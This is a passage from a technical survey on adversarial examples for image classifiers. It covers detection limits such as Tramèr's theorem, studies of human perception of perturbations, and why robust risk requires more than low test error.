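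| When they arrive | Usually in the data for training or estimation | In use | In use, or in training if the attacker poisons the data |
| How many there are | A small fraction of the dataset | Anything from one odd picture to every picture from a new camera | As many as the attacker can submit |
| How far they lie from normal data | Far, often without limit | Slightly or very far | Any distance; within the budget under the narrow definition |
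| What must be protected | The estimate or the trained model | The answer, if the input has a sensible one | The answer to every input the attacker may send |

The last row matters because refusing to answer is sometimes the right response. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, distinguishes slight disturbances, such as sensor noise or typing errors, from inputs that the system could not be expected to process meaningfully. A system should handle the disturbances correctly and catch the inputs it cannot meaningfully process. An X-ray classifier, for example, should cope with a little blur but refuse a holiday photograph. The guideline groups adversarial examples with the slight disturbances, so by its standard a system should answer them correctly, not just catch them.

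The boundary between the two kinds of input depends on what the system is for. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that a requirement such as "robust to dissimilar inputs" is too vague to test, because a model may generalise well within its field but fail completely outside it. Whoever sets the requirement has to specify which changes the system should handle.

The categories also overlap. Poisoned training points can be both malicious and outliers. Diakonikolas and Kane discuss poisoned data together with natural outliers in biological data, because a contamination model limits how many points are bad, regardless of who made them bad. A foggy photograph that a driver's camera happens to take is an unexpected input, but the same photograph is malicious if an attacker picks it because the model fails on fog.

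### An adversarial example that is not an outlier

An adversarial example can also lie at a normal distance from other data. The linear classifier described earlier has 3,072 inputs with weights of +0.05 or −0.05, and an attacker lowers its score by 1.54 by moving each input by 0.01. If each pixel within a class varies independently around its average with a standard deviation of 0.2, the attacker moves each pixel by only one-twentieth of a standard deviation, which usually barely changes the image's distance from the class average.

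A typical image in this class then lies 0.2 × √3,072 ≈ 11.085 from the class average. The distance differs from image to image, with a standard deviation of about 0.14. The attacker's perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.554. It is typically almost at right angles to the image's own deviation from the average, so by Pythagoras's theorem the new distance is about

√(11.085² + 0.554²) ≈ 11.099

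The distance has grown by 0.014, a tenth of its natural spread, so a detector that rejected images for being too far from the class average would be nearly useless against this attack.

The effect on the score is much larger. Natural variations in the pixels mostly cancel out when the classifier adds them up, so the score has a standard deviation of 0.05 × 0.2 × √3,072 ≈ 0.554. The attacker changes the score by 1.54, which is 2.8 times that standard deviation. In the one direction that determines the score, a natural image typically deviates from the average by 0.2, and the attacker moves it by 0.554.

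A detector could check the score instead of the distance, but the score is also what separates the two classes. Suppose that images of this class have an average score of +1 and images of the other class average −1, with the same spread. The attack lowers an average image's score from +1 to −0.54, which is less than one standard deviation from the other class's average, so the changed image has a normal score for the wrong class.

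Neighbouring pixels in natural images tend to have similar values, so these images vary very little in some directions of pixel space. A perturbation in one of those directions can stand out, and a detector can test for this. But an attacker who knows what the detector measures can search for a perturbation that avoids detection.

### Whether detectors can catch adversarial examples

Many researchers turned to detection because they could not get models to classify adversarial examples correctly. Carlini and Wagner attacked ten early detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and concluded that the properties researchers had thought were inherent to adversarial examples were not. Several of the detectors failed even against an attacker who did not know they were there. An attacker who does know can add the detector's score to the attack's objective, then search for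 an image that the model misclassifies and the detector accepts as normal. Newer papers such as *GraphRectify* (2026) therefore test detectors against attacks of this kind.

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) ran such attacks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, on four simple detectors, each set to wrongly reject about 5% of clean images. On three sets of small photographs, the attacks got past the detectors 97% to 100% of the time. One detector measured how far the network's internal activations were from normal, in units of their usual spread. On CIFAR-10, the attack made images look more normal to this detector than clean images did. A random adversarial example looked more anomalous than a random clean image in only about 0.6% of comparisons. Rejecting images that look too normal would probably not help for long, since the attacker could aim for an average score instead.

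Vashagh and Razavi-Far also built a better detector. They copied the classifier and trained the copy, called the verifier, to recover the correct label from images designed to fool both networks. The system rejects an image if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's answer. Attackers who knew about the verifier got past it 51% to 57% of the time under the ℓ∞ norm. Most of this protection came from training on attacks aimed at the verifier. Without that training, attackers got past it 99.8% of the time on CIFAR-10. The protection was much less reliable under the ℓ2 norm, which the training had not covered. One ℓ2 attack got past the verifier 96% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 95% on house numbers, but 38% on the third dataset.

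The verifier also wrongly rejected 5.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images. If one image in 10,000 came from an attacker, a million images would include 100 attacks. At these rates, the verifier would catch about 43 of them and raise about 56,000 false alarms.

#### Tramèr's theorem

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that there is a limit to how much easier detection is than classification, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong. Tramèr's detector is a classifier that may refuse to answer. It is robust on a clean image at distance ε if it classifies that image correctly and, for every image within ε of it, either gives the right label or refuses. He shows how to turn any such detector into an ordinary classifier that never refuses and is robust at distance ε/2.

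The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the image, which an attacker may have changed by up to ε/2.
2. If the detector accepts the image, give the detector's label.
3. If it refuses, search all images within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and give that image's label.

The search always succeeds, because the clean image is within ε/2 of the changed image and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image first, but that image is also within ε/2 of the changed image, so it is within ε of the clean one. The detector is robust at that distance and has accepted the image, so the image's label must be right.

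Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender repeats each bit three times, so that every valid message is 000 or 111. Turning one valid message into the other takes three flips, so the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but can correct only one. Similarly, a detector can handle perturbations about twice as large as a classifier can.

He also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector refuses an input whenever the classifier would give a different label to some image within ε/2 of it. This detector may refuse many clean images, and its clean accuracy is only guaranteed to match the classifier's robust accuracy.

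The theorem gives a way to check claims about detectors. One paper reported a detector with 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9. If that were true, a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45 would exist, but the best known classifier reached only 30%. Tramèr examined 14 detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. The main reason was that most of their designers had tested them only against fixed attacks. Results for defences with mathematical proofs agreed well with the theorem. A detector had a proven robust accuracy of 37% at 8/255, and a classifier had 39% at 4/255.

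The 2026 verifier passes this check, so its results are believable. Tramèr estimates a detector's robust accuracy by subtracting the rates of false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary classifier errors from 100%. For the verifier on CIFAR-10, this gives 100 − 5.6 − 57.2 − 7.0 ≈ 30% at 8/255. The theorem then implies a classifier with about 30% robust accuracy at 4/255, below the roughly 79% that adversarial training had reached by 2021. The verifier's results are also far below what the theorem suggests a detector could achieve.

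Step 3 of the proof requires a search through all the images in a ball, which is not feasible for a neural network. A fast robust detector could therefore exist even if no fast robust classifier does. Tramèr doubts that this offers much hope, because a lack of training data seems to hold back robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, and his construction needs no extra data, but he acknowledges that nobody knows for certain. The proof also needs a true distance, so it does not cover attacks such as stickers, whose size researchers usually measure by area.

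#### Looking at more than one input

Tramèr's detector examines each input alone. In the statistical example, the corrupted points looked normal one at a time but stood out as a group, and some defences similarly try to detect attacks from groups of inputs. An attacker without a copy of the model may have to send it thousands of similar images to find one that fools it. A "stateful" detector records past queries and checks them for such a series.

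*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that two attacks of this kind never succeeded against its system, while in one setting they succeeded 35% and 55% of the time against an earlier detector, Blacklight. An attack designed to evade stateful detectors produced adversarial examples only by adding a lot of noise, which the paper says defeats the purpose. This is a problem only for attackers who need a small change, and many do not. Stateful detection also gives little protection against attackers who have a copy of the model or build the attack on a similar one, because they may need only one query.

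In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) studied a learner that sees a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before it answers and may refuse some of them. They proved that it can keep its error rate on the batch low while seldom refusing inputs that resemble the training data. This holds for inputs of any kind, including those chosen by an attacker who knows everything about the system. But the learner may refuse many inputs that don't resemble the training data, including harmless unexpected ones such as photographs taken in fog. The proof covers only classes of functions of limited complexity and assumes that the learner can find the function that best fits the training data, which can be hard in practice.

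#### What would settle the question

The best evidence that detection can suffice would be a detector with clearly higher robust accuracy at ε than the best classifier has at ε/2. The detector would have to keep that advantage against attackers who had studied it and could use several norms, while rejecting few clean images. A task with a fast robust detector but provably no fast robust classifier would show that the gap in Tramèr's theorem is real. A fast version of his construction would close the gap, but he thinks his method is unlikely to produce one.

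Even a detector that passed such tests would be enough only where the system can safely refuse an input. A spam filter can hold a doubtful message for a person to read. But an attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign still succeeds if the detector rejects the sign and the car drives on. The tests would therefore also have to cover what the system does after it refuses an input.

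## Whether the change has to be imperceptible

Neither the narrow nor the broad definition of an adversarial example requires the change to be too small to see, although many people think of adversarial examples as images with imperceptible changes. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that if adversarial examples were imperceptible by definition, none could fool people, because a change that alters a person's answer also alters what the person perceives.

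This section uses the narrow definition, except for some attacks that alter an image without any norm limit.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

A changed image can have any of these properties:

- Nobody can tell it from the original when the two are side by side.
- Nobody who sees it alone suspects a change.
- It keeps the content that matters, such as the face of a particular person.
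- It keeps its true label, so a picture of a cat still shows a cat.

They can come apart:

| Change | Same beside the original | Unsuspicious alone | Same content | Same true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel of a photograph moves by 1/255 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A garish patch covers one corner of a portrait | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A different cat replaces the cat in a photograph | No | Yes | No | Yes |
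| A few pen strokes turn a 3 into an 8 | No | Yes | No | No |

If nobody can tell an image from its original, the image almost certainly has the other three properties too. An imperceptible change is therefore a safe choice for an experiment, but most purposes don't require one.

The narrow definition relies only on the true label staying the same, because researchers copy the original image's label to the changed one. The ordinary-error view relies on this too, since the noise in the photographs that Ford and colleagues used can be obvious, but a model that misclassifies one has made a mistake only if the old label still applies. The broad definition requires none of the four properties. A particular attack may need one of them, as when a disguise has to look like a real face, though Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling case of an attacker who needed an image indistinguishable from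 its original.

For attacks without a norm limit, *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal definition that combines two of the properties. Let x be an image that the model classifies correctly and x' the altered version. The label people most often give x' must match the label of x, and the model must give x' a different one. People also rate how modified each picture looks when they see it alone, and the average ratings of altered and original pictures must differ by no more than a tolerance Δ. The altered pictures are compared with originals from the same source rather than with ideal photographs, because many old ImageNet pictures look odd even when unaltered.

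### Pixel distance and what people see

Norms are a poor measure of visibility. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a person, but for most images it is a large change in any norm. Suppose a picture of 224 by 224 pixels is dark grey (0.2) on the left and light grey (0.8) on the right. A one-pixel shift changes the 672 numbers in a single column by 0.6 each. The ℓ∞ norm of this change is 0.6, about 38 times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. Its ℓ2 norm is 0.6 × √672 ≈ 15.6. Changing every number in the picture by 4/255 would give an ℓ2 norm of only about 6.1.

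One change to an image can also be obvious while another, at the same distance from the original, is invisible. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* includes a photograph of a goldfinch in which a pineapple replaces the bird, at an ℓ2 distance of 19. Random noise with the same norm is imperceptible because it is spread over the whole picture. The same problem will arise in any collection of photographs with small objects, since covering a small object takes only a small ℓ2 change.

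No value of ε separates the changes people notice from the ones they don't. Gilmer and colleagues explain that the images at exactly distance ε from an original include some that look obviously different and others that people need a long time to tell apart from it. Whether people notice a change also depends on how long they look and whether they are looking for one.

How noticeable a change is also depends on where in the picture it is. In *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020) compared an ordinary many-step attack with a version that changes only busy regions and not smooth ones, such as clear sky. They showed 35 people pairs of images for five seconds each and asked whether the two were identical. People noticed the ordinary attack more often than not. They usually missed the hidden version, although they still reported a difference more often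 than for two copies of the same picture. Both attacks continued until the network was 99% confident in the wrong label, which probably made them easier to see than attacks that stop as soon as the network picks a wrong label.

### Learned perceptual distances

Some researchers have proposed limiting an attacker's changes by a learned perceptual distance instead of a norm. Such a distance compares the internal activations that two images produce in a trained neural network, rather than their pixels. Shifting an image by one pixel can change many pixel values a lot, but it should have little effect on the shapes and textures that the network detects, so the distance can be small. Designers can also fit the distance to people's judgements of which images look alike.

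Fazlija and colleagues tested how well automated measures of image quality, including learned ones, agree with people's judgments. They ran six published attacks that don't limit the norm of the pixel changes. Three recolour the image, and the other three (DA, AdvPP and ACA) use image-generating diffusion models. Each of 346 people rated 50 real ImageNet photographs and 50 altered ones, one at a time, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The last column of the table combines eight automated measures, and a higher score is meant to indicate a more convincing attack.

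| Attack | Images that fooled the model | Average rating, altered | Average rating, real | Combined automated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 17 |
| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 21 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 11 |
| DA | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 21 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 19 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 31 |

NCF came first by a wide margin on the automated measures, but people found it the most obvious of the six. It often recolours an entire image, and in one example it gave a picture of a green lizard an unrealistic red tint. AdvPP, which people found the most convincing, came fifth on the automated measures.

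Most of the eight measures compare whole collections of images. TOPIQ, a learned measure that compares each altered image with its original, matched people's judgements somewhat better. But it gave AdvPP and NCF almost the same score, and it ranked ACA last although people found ACA fairly convincing. One likely reason is that ACA makes new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals, which TOPIQ penalises. People saw each picture alone, so they had no original to compare it with. A measure that detects differences between two images well may therefore predict poorly whether one of them looks suspicious.

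Fazlija and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to rate the pictures. Rating one attack's versions of all the photographs would cost about $5, compared with about £215 for a study with people. GPT-4o gave negative ratings to 95% of NCF's images but only 29% of AdvPP's, so it could screen out crude attacks but missed most images from the best attack.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs* also proves a theoretical limit that applies to every distance, learned or not. Suppose a distance places every image closer to all images with the same true label than to any image with a different label. Then one labelled example of each class would be enough to classify every image correctly, by giving each new image the label of its nearest example. Building such a distance is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier. The proof does not rule out a distance that works only for small changes,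 or one that ignores labels and predicts what people notice.

### Whether people notice

People miss the smallest ℓ∞ perturbations but often notice larger ones when they are looking for them. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) recruited 330 people online and showed each of them ten photographs of birds, each in a clean version and four versions attacked at budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants had to say whether each of the 50 pictures was perturbed. They did poorly at the smallest budgets, but detected more than half of the perturbed pictures at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255.

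The conditions made detection easier than usual. People knew to look for perturbations and had seen examples at 8/255 and 1/255 before they started. They also saw the same photograph five times, so they could compare versions from memory. Four-fifths of the pictures were perturbed, and someone who answered "perturbed" every time would have detected all of those. Interpreting the detection rates therefore requires knowing how often people called a clean picture perturbed. Redgrave and Czajka plot that rate but do not use it to correct the detection rates.

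An attacker would not have needed the larger budgets against an ordinary model. A ResNet-50 trained on these birds in the usual way fell from 73.7% accuracy to 0.15% at 1/255, where people almost always missed the change to the image. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored only 34.6% on clean pictures, 27.8% at 1/255 and 4.6% at 8/255. If a person checks the images, adversarial training may help by pushing attackers towards changes that the person can see. For this reason, Redgrave and Czajka argue that robustness to the smallest changes matters most.

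The results are different when people judge whether a picture seems natural. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020) showed attacked photographs one at a time to 130 people and asked whether each was "natural and realistic". People said yes 77.3% of the time for pictures attacked at 16/255, double the largest budget in the bird study, but only 19.0% of the time for pictures with a conspicuous patch. They said yes 80.7% of the time when the attack had no size limit and imitated the colours and textures of another photograph.

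Duan and colleagues give no figure for clean photographs, and they used different pictures than the bird study did, so the percentages are not directly comparable. But both results can be true, because a person may accept a grainy photograph as natural and still correctly report a perturbation when asked to look for one.

Fazlija and colleagues also had people judge pictures one at a time, but got much worse results for the attackers. They counted an attack as imperceptible only if there was good statistical evidence that its average rating was within 0.2 of the rating for real photographs. This is a stricter test than failing to find a difference, which can happen because a study is too small. None of the six attacks passed, although earlier papers had claimed attacks like these were imperceptible. AdvPP had the smallest gap, about 1.1.

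The gaps may have been wider because every participant had first shown that they could pick out modified images, and because the attacks had to fool an adversarially trained network, which may have required more obvious changes. The better attacks also made people less sure about the real photographs, which had an average rating of 0.59 when mixed with AdvPP's images and 1.03 when mixed with NCF's.

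### Whether perturbations influence people

A perturbation that looks like harmless noise could still affect what people think they see. Elsayed and colleagues tested this with perturbations that fooled ten networks at once. They added a layer to the networks that blurred the images roughly as the eye does. They showed each picture to people for about 63 milliseconds, covered it with flashing patterns, and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 on the 0-to-255 scale, which was enough to notice but too little to change what the picture showed to someone with time to look.

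The 38 people in the study made more mistakes on the perturbed pictures than on clean ones. Noise alone could cause this by making a picture harder to read, so as a control, Elsayed and colleagues also flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it. Flipping keeps the perturbation's size and general appearance but breaks its match with the picture. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. People also made fewer mistakes with the flipped perturbations than with the original ones, although the difference was less clear for pictures of spiders and snakes.

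In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". They chose the attacker's class more often than chance. But people with unlimited viewing time were generally not fooled.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) estimate that the error rate in the first experiment was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the attack than with flipped perturbations. When they let another 50 people look at cats and dogs without a time limit, the error rates were 13.5% with the attack and 8.9% with the flipped version. They concluded that such large perturbations may partly work by covering details that people need.

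They therefore ran three more experiments with smaller perturbations and no time limit, each with nearly 400 people. In every trial, two versions of the same picture stayed on the screen until the person chose one. The perturbation budgets were 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255. If the perturbations had no influence, people would choose the networks' favoured version 50% of the time.

| The two versions | Example question | Choices above 50% (95% confidence interval) |
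|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like to networks, and the same cat made less so | Which looks more like a cat? | 3 to 5 points |
| Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same picture with that perturbation flipped left to right | Which looks more like a cat? | 5 to 7 points |
| An omelette perturbed towards "cat", and the same omelette perturbed towards "truck" | Which looks more like a cat? (or a truck?) | 5 to 7 points |

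Each experiment has a weakness that another one covers. In the first, the attack might simply have sharpened or blurred the cat. The second used two perturbations of exactly the same size, but one might still have been easier to see, and people might have preferred the more distorted picture. In a further check, the attacked version did look more distorted, but this did not explain people's choices. In the third, people chose differently between the same two pictures depending on the question, so they were not just picking whichever looked odder. The third experiment's weakness is that it makes little sense to ask which omelette looks more like a cat.

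The bias was reliable even at the smallest budget, but it was tiny. At a budget of 2, people in the third experiment chose the version that the networks favoured 52% of the time. A network that had not been used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time.

These people were slightly biased, which is different from being fooled. A fooled network gives a wrong answer when asked what a picture shows. These people were choosing between two pictures of the same omelette, so a very weak signal could tip the choice without anyone having to believe that the omelette was a cat. People made relatively few mistakes when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single pictures, even at a budget of 16.

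Some of the gap between people and networks comes from lapses of attention, since people who aren't looking choose at random. Veerabadran and colleagues think other differences matter more. For example, people learn from much richer experience than a set of labelled photographs, and the brain's visual areas have many feedback connections that most of these networks lack.

Brain recordings also suggest that sensitivity to small perturbations need not lead to mistakes. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) recorded from the part of a monkey's brain that carries out the last stage of object recognition. The neurons responded to perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of 1, less than the 1.73 needed to turn one pixel from black to white. They were about ten times less sensitive than comparable units in an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained ones. Their true sensitivity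 may be higher, because the researchers found the perturbations using an imperfect model of the neurons. But the researchers did not test whether the monkey mistook one object for another.

Researchers who test adversarial examples on people also need a way to decide which answer is right. Elsayed and colleagues could say that hurried viewers were wrong because unhurried viewers still saw the original class. If a perturbation changed the answers of unhurried viewers too, researchers would need another way to decide whether it had fooled them or changed what the picture showed.

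### Changes that alter the true label

A model can also make the opposite mistake, keeping its old answer when a change within the perturbation budget alters the true label. The usual robustness test counts that answer as correct.

Jacobsen and colleagues defined this kind of failure in 2019 without limiting the size of the change. *Fundamental Tradeoffs* adds a limit, because without one an attacker who started with an 8 could replace it with any other digit that the model misread as an 8.

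The paper tests the idea on handwritten digits. For each test digit, a program looked for the most similar training digit of another class, after small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the test digit within an ℓ∞ budget. The program did this for 100 digits at each of two budgets, and one of the researchers also altered digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. A change succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

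| Budget | Changed by the program | Changed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Goodfellow's measurements had suggested that a change of 0.3 was too small to turn one digit into another, but he compared only digits in the dataset. An altered 3 can look like a 5 to people after a much smaller change than it would need to match any 5 in the dataset.

Adversarial training made models worse on these images. When people read one of the program's images at a budget of 0.3 as a new digit, an ordinary network agreed with them 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that budget never did. There were only about twenty such images, but the pattern was similar at 0.4, where more labels changed. Even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than the ordinary network.

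Another network had the same problem despite a proof that it would give at least 87% of test digits their original label under any change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images with changes up to that size, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label still applies after the change.

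These networks can score well on ordinary tests because the dataset contains only neat, centred digits, so a crude feature can be both predictive and very hard to change. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 even after every pixel is changed by 0.4, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Training on shifted and rotated digits made the robust networks agree with people more often, but those trained for large budgets still did worse than an ordinary network.

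There is less evidence for photographs. *Fundamental Tradeoffs* cites earlier work in which a perturbation of 16/255 made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. It also cites a study in which perturbations of 25/255 reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images. Both perturbations are more than three times the usual budgets. Label changes within the usual budgets are probably rare, but these studies do not rule them out.

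### What would settle the question for a given use

Whether an attack has to be imperceptible depends on whether someone who could stop it sees the input before the system acts on it. If nobody else is watching, as when a thief holds something up to a stolen phone to unlock it, the change can be visible.

If someone checks the inputs, the best evidence would come from testing people who do that job, under their usual conditions. The study should show them the original picture alongside the submitted one only if they have it in their normal work. It should give them their normal amount of time and make attacks about as rare as they are in practice. It should also count false alarms, since a checker who rejects many honest inputs is of little use. The test should include the least visible attacks that work on the actual model, because people who catch a crude attack may miss a better one.

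The main question for a benchmark is whether the copied labels are right. Researchers could check this by asking people to label images perturbed at the proposed budget, including images that someone has deliberately tried to turn into another class. Random perturbations would be a weak test because they rarely produce a recognisable new object. If people often choose a new label, the budget is too large for that dataset, even if an ordinary attack at the same budget looks like faint noise.

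## Why worst-case robustness demands more than low test error

A model with very low test error can still fail on almost every input if an attacker can change its inputs slightly. Redgrave and Czajka trained an ordinary ResNet-18 that classified 91.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Under attack, its accuracy fell to 39.2% at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, 6.5% at 2/255, and 0.04% at 4/255, half the usual budget. A larger network was more accurate on clean images (93.6%) but slightly less accurate at 1/255 (37.5%).

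This section uses the narrow definition of an adversarial example.

### Standard risk and robust risk

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, define two error rates for a random input x with label y:

- standard risk: the probability that f(x) ≠ y;
- robust risk: the probability that f(x + δ) ≠ y for some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Robust risk can never be lower than standard risk, because the attacker can always choose δ = 0 and leave the input unchanged. Any input the model already gets wrong therefore counts toward both risks. Robust risk also can't fall as ε grows, because a larger ball contains every perturbation in a smaller one.

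A low robust risk requires predictions that are correct as well as stable under perturbation. If two classes are equally common, a classifier that predicts the same class for every input is perfectly stable, but its robust risk is 50%.

Robust risk is still an average over the data, with the attacker choosing the perturbation for a randomly drawn image. A robust risk of 5% means that one image in twenty has a perturbation within the budget that makes the model misclassify it, and an attacker who can also choose the image will pick one of those. The average can also hide failure on a whole class. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, point out that mistakes on a very rare class barely affect overall accuracy. If stop signs made up 1% of a collection of road signs, failing on all of them under attack would add at most one percentage point to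 a model's robust risk. A guarantee for a particular input therefore requires certifying that input.

### How rare errors can be close to every input

Suppose inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a model errs only in ten strips, each 0.001 wide, centred at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The strips cover 1% of the interval, so the test error is 1%. But every point is within 0.0495 of a strip, so an attacker who can change an input by up to 0.05 can always move it into one, and the robust risk is 100%.

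With a smaller budget ε, an adversary can cause errors only at points in a strip or within ε of one, so the robust risk is 10 × (0.001 + 2ε). At ε = 0.01, this is 21%.

The arrangement of the errors matters as much as their total size:

| Where the model errs | Test error | Robust risk at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten strips, each 0.001 wide | 1% | 100% |
| Ten strips, each 0.0001 wide | 0.1% | 100% |
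| One strip in the middle, 0.01 wide | 1% | 11% |

Making the strips ten times thinner removes 90% of the test errors but doesn't help against this attacker. Gathering the errors in one place helps a lot, although the test error stays the same. In high-dimensional spaces, however, even errors gathered in one place can be close to almost every input.

### The concentric-spheres experiment

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studied this with a task in which the true label of every possible input is known. Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space that lies on one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The model has to decide which sphere the point is on.

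"Adversarial Spheres" describes a network trained to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. After training on 50 million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. A projected gradient descent attack then moved points only along their own sphere, so that their true labels could not change. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In versions of the task with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

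The geometry of spheres explains much of this. In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever direction one calls north. On the inner sphere, a random point is typically only about 1/√500 ≈ 0.045 above or below the equator. If a model's errors fill a cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the surface, the cap has to extend down to a height of about 0.10, which brings it close to most points. No other region of the same size is further from a random point on average. In general, if a model errs on a fraction μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

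Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

For n = 500, this limit is 0.10 at an error rate of 1% and 0.23 at an error rate of one in 10 million. A model with 100,000 times fewer errors can therefore keep those errors only a little more than twice as far away. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and the distance was close to the limit whenever they could measure the error rate.

One of these designs shows how a model can be right almost all the time without learning the correct rule. After a rotation, the network multiplies the square of each coordinate by a learned coefficient and classifies the point as "outer sphere" if the total is above 1. It classifies every point correctly only if all 500 coefficients lie between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. When Gilmer and colleagues trained it on a million points, it made no mistakes on 20 million test points, although most of its coefficients were outside this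 range. On a typical point, the effects of coefficients that are too high and too low average out. But if one coefficient is 1.2, a point on the inner sphere that lies on that coefficient's axis has a total of 1.2, so the network misclassifies it. An attacker can cause similar errors by moving other points towards that axis.

With an unlimited supply of new training points, the same network learned a perfect rule. But when Gilmer and colleagues started it from perfect coefficients and trained it further, they could find adversarial examples after 1,000 steps. Ordinary training minimizes only the average loss, which kept falling while the worst-case loss rose.

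The limit for spheres does not carry over directly to real images. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region of errors with an error rate of 1% and an average ℓ2 distance to the nearest error of 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was only 1.3, so the network could have been much more robust without being more accurate.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that does much better on the spheres, classifying points almost perfectly after training on only a modest number of them. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, while points on the outer sphere are further from each other and from the inner ones. If a program links every pair of points closer than a threshold slightly above 1.41, the inner points form one large cluster and the outer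 points remain isolated, even after small perturbations.

### Why robustness can take more training data

Schmidt and colleagues proved that a learner can need far more examples to reach a low robust risk than a low standard risk. In their model, each input is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. The average input is θ for class +1 and −θ for class −1. Each input is its class average plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each number.

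For example, suppose d is 10,000, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ is 5. The sign of a single number indicates the correct class only 58% of the time, but all 10,000 numbers together indicate it very reliably.

1. The learner sees one labelled example and uses y·x as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is the correct entry of θ plus noise of standard deviation 5.
2. The classifier multiplies each number in a new input by its weight and adds up the results. For clean inputs of class +1, this score averages 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,600. It is negative less than once in 10,000 inputs, so one example was enough for a very low standard risk.
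3. An attacker moves each number by ε in the direction that lowers the score. The score falls by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. The noise makes these sizes about 4.1 on average, although the correct entries have size 1. At ε = 0.5, the score falls by about 20,300, which is twice its average, so the attack nearly always succeeds.
4. With n examples, the learner can average them, which divides the noise in the weights by √n.

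| Training examples | Average clean score | Fall under attack at ε = 0.5 | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,300 | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 7,500 | About 0.5% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 | Almost 0% |

The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) explain the theorem by splitting the score into similar parts. The effects of noise in the weights mostly cancel out on clean inputs but add up under attack, as in the earlier linear classifier example.

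The square root of the dimension arises because, in higher dimensions, one example can give a low standard risk even with more noise. If d grows 16-fold to 160,000, σ can double to 10 and one example still gives a very low standard risk. But the learner then has to average four times as many examples to bring the noise in each weight back to its earlier level. Schmidt and colleagues therefore let σ grow in proportion to the fourth root of d. One example is then enough for a standard risk of at most 1%, while a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough for a robust risk of at most 1%.

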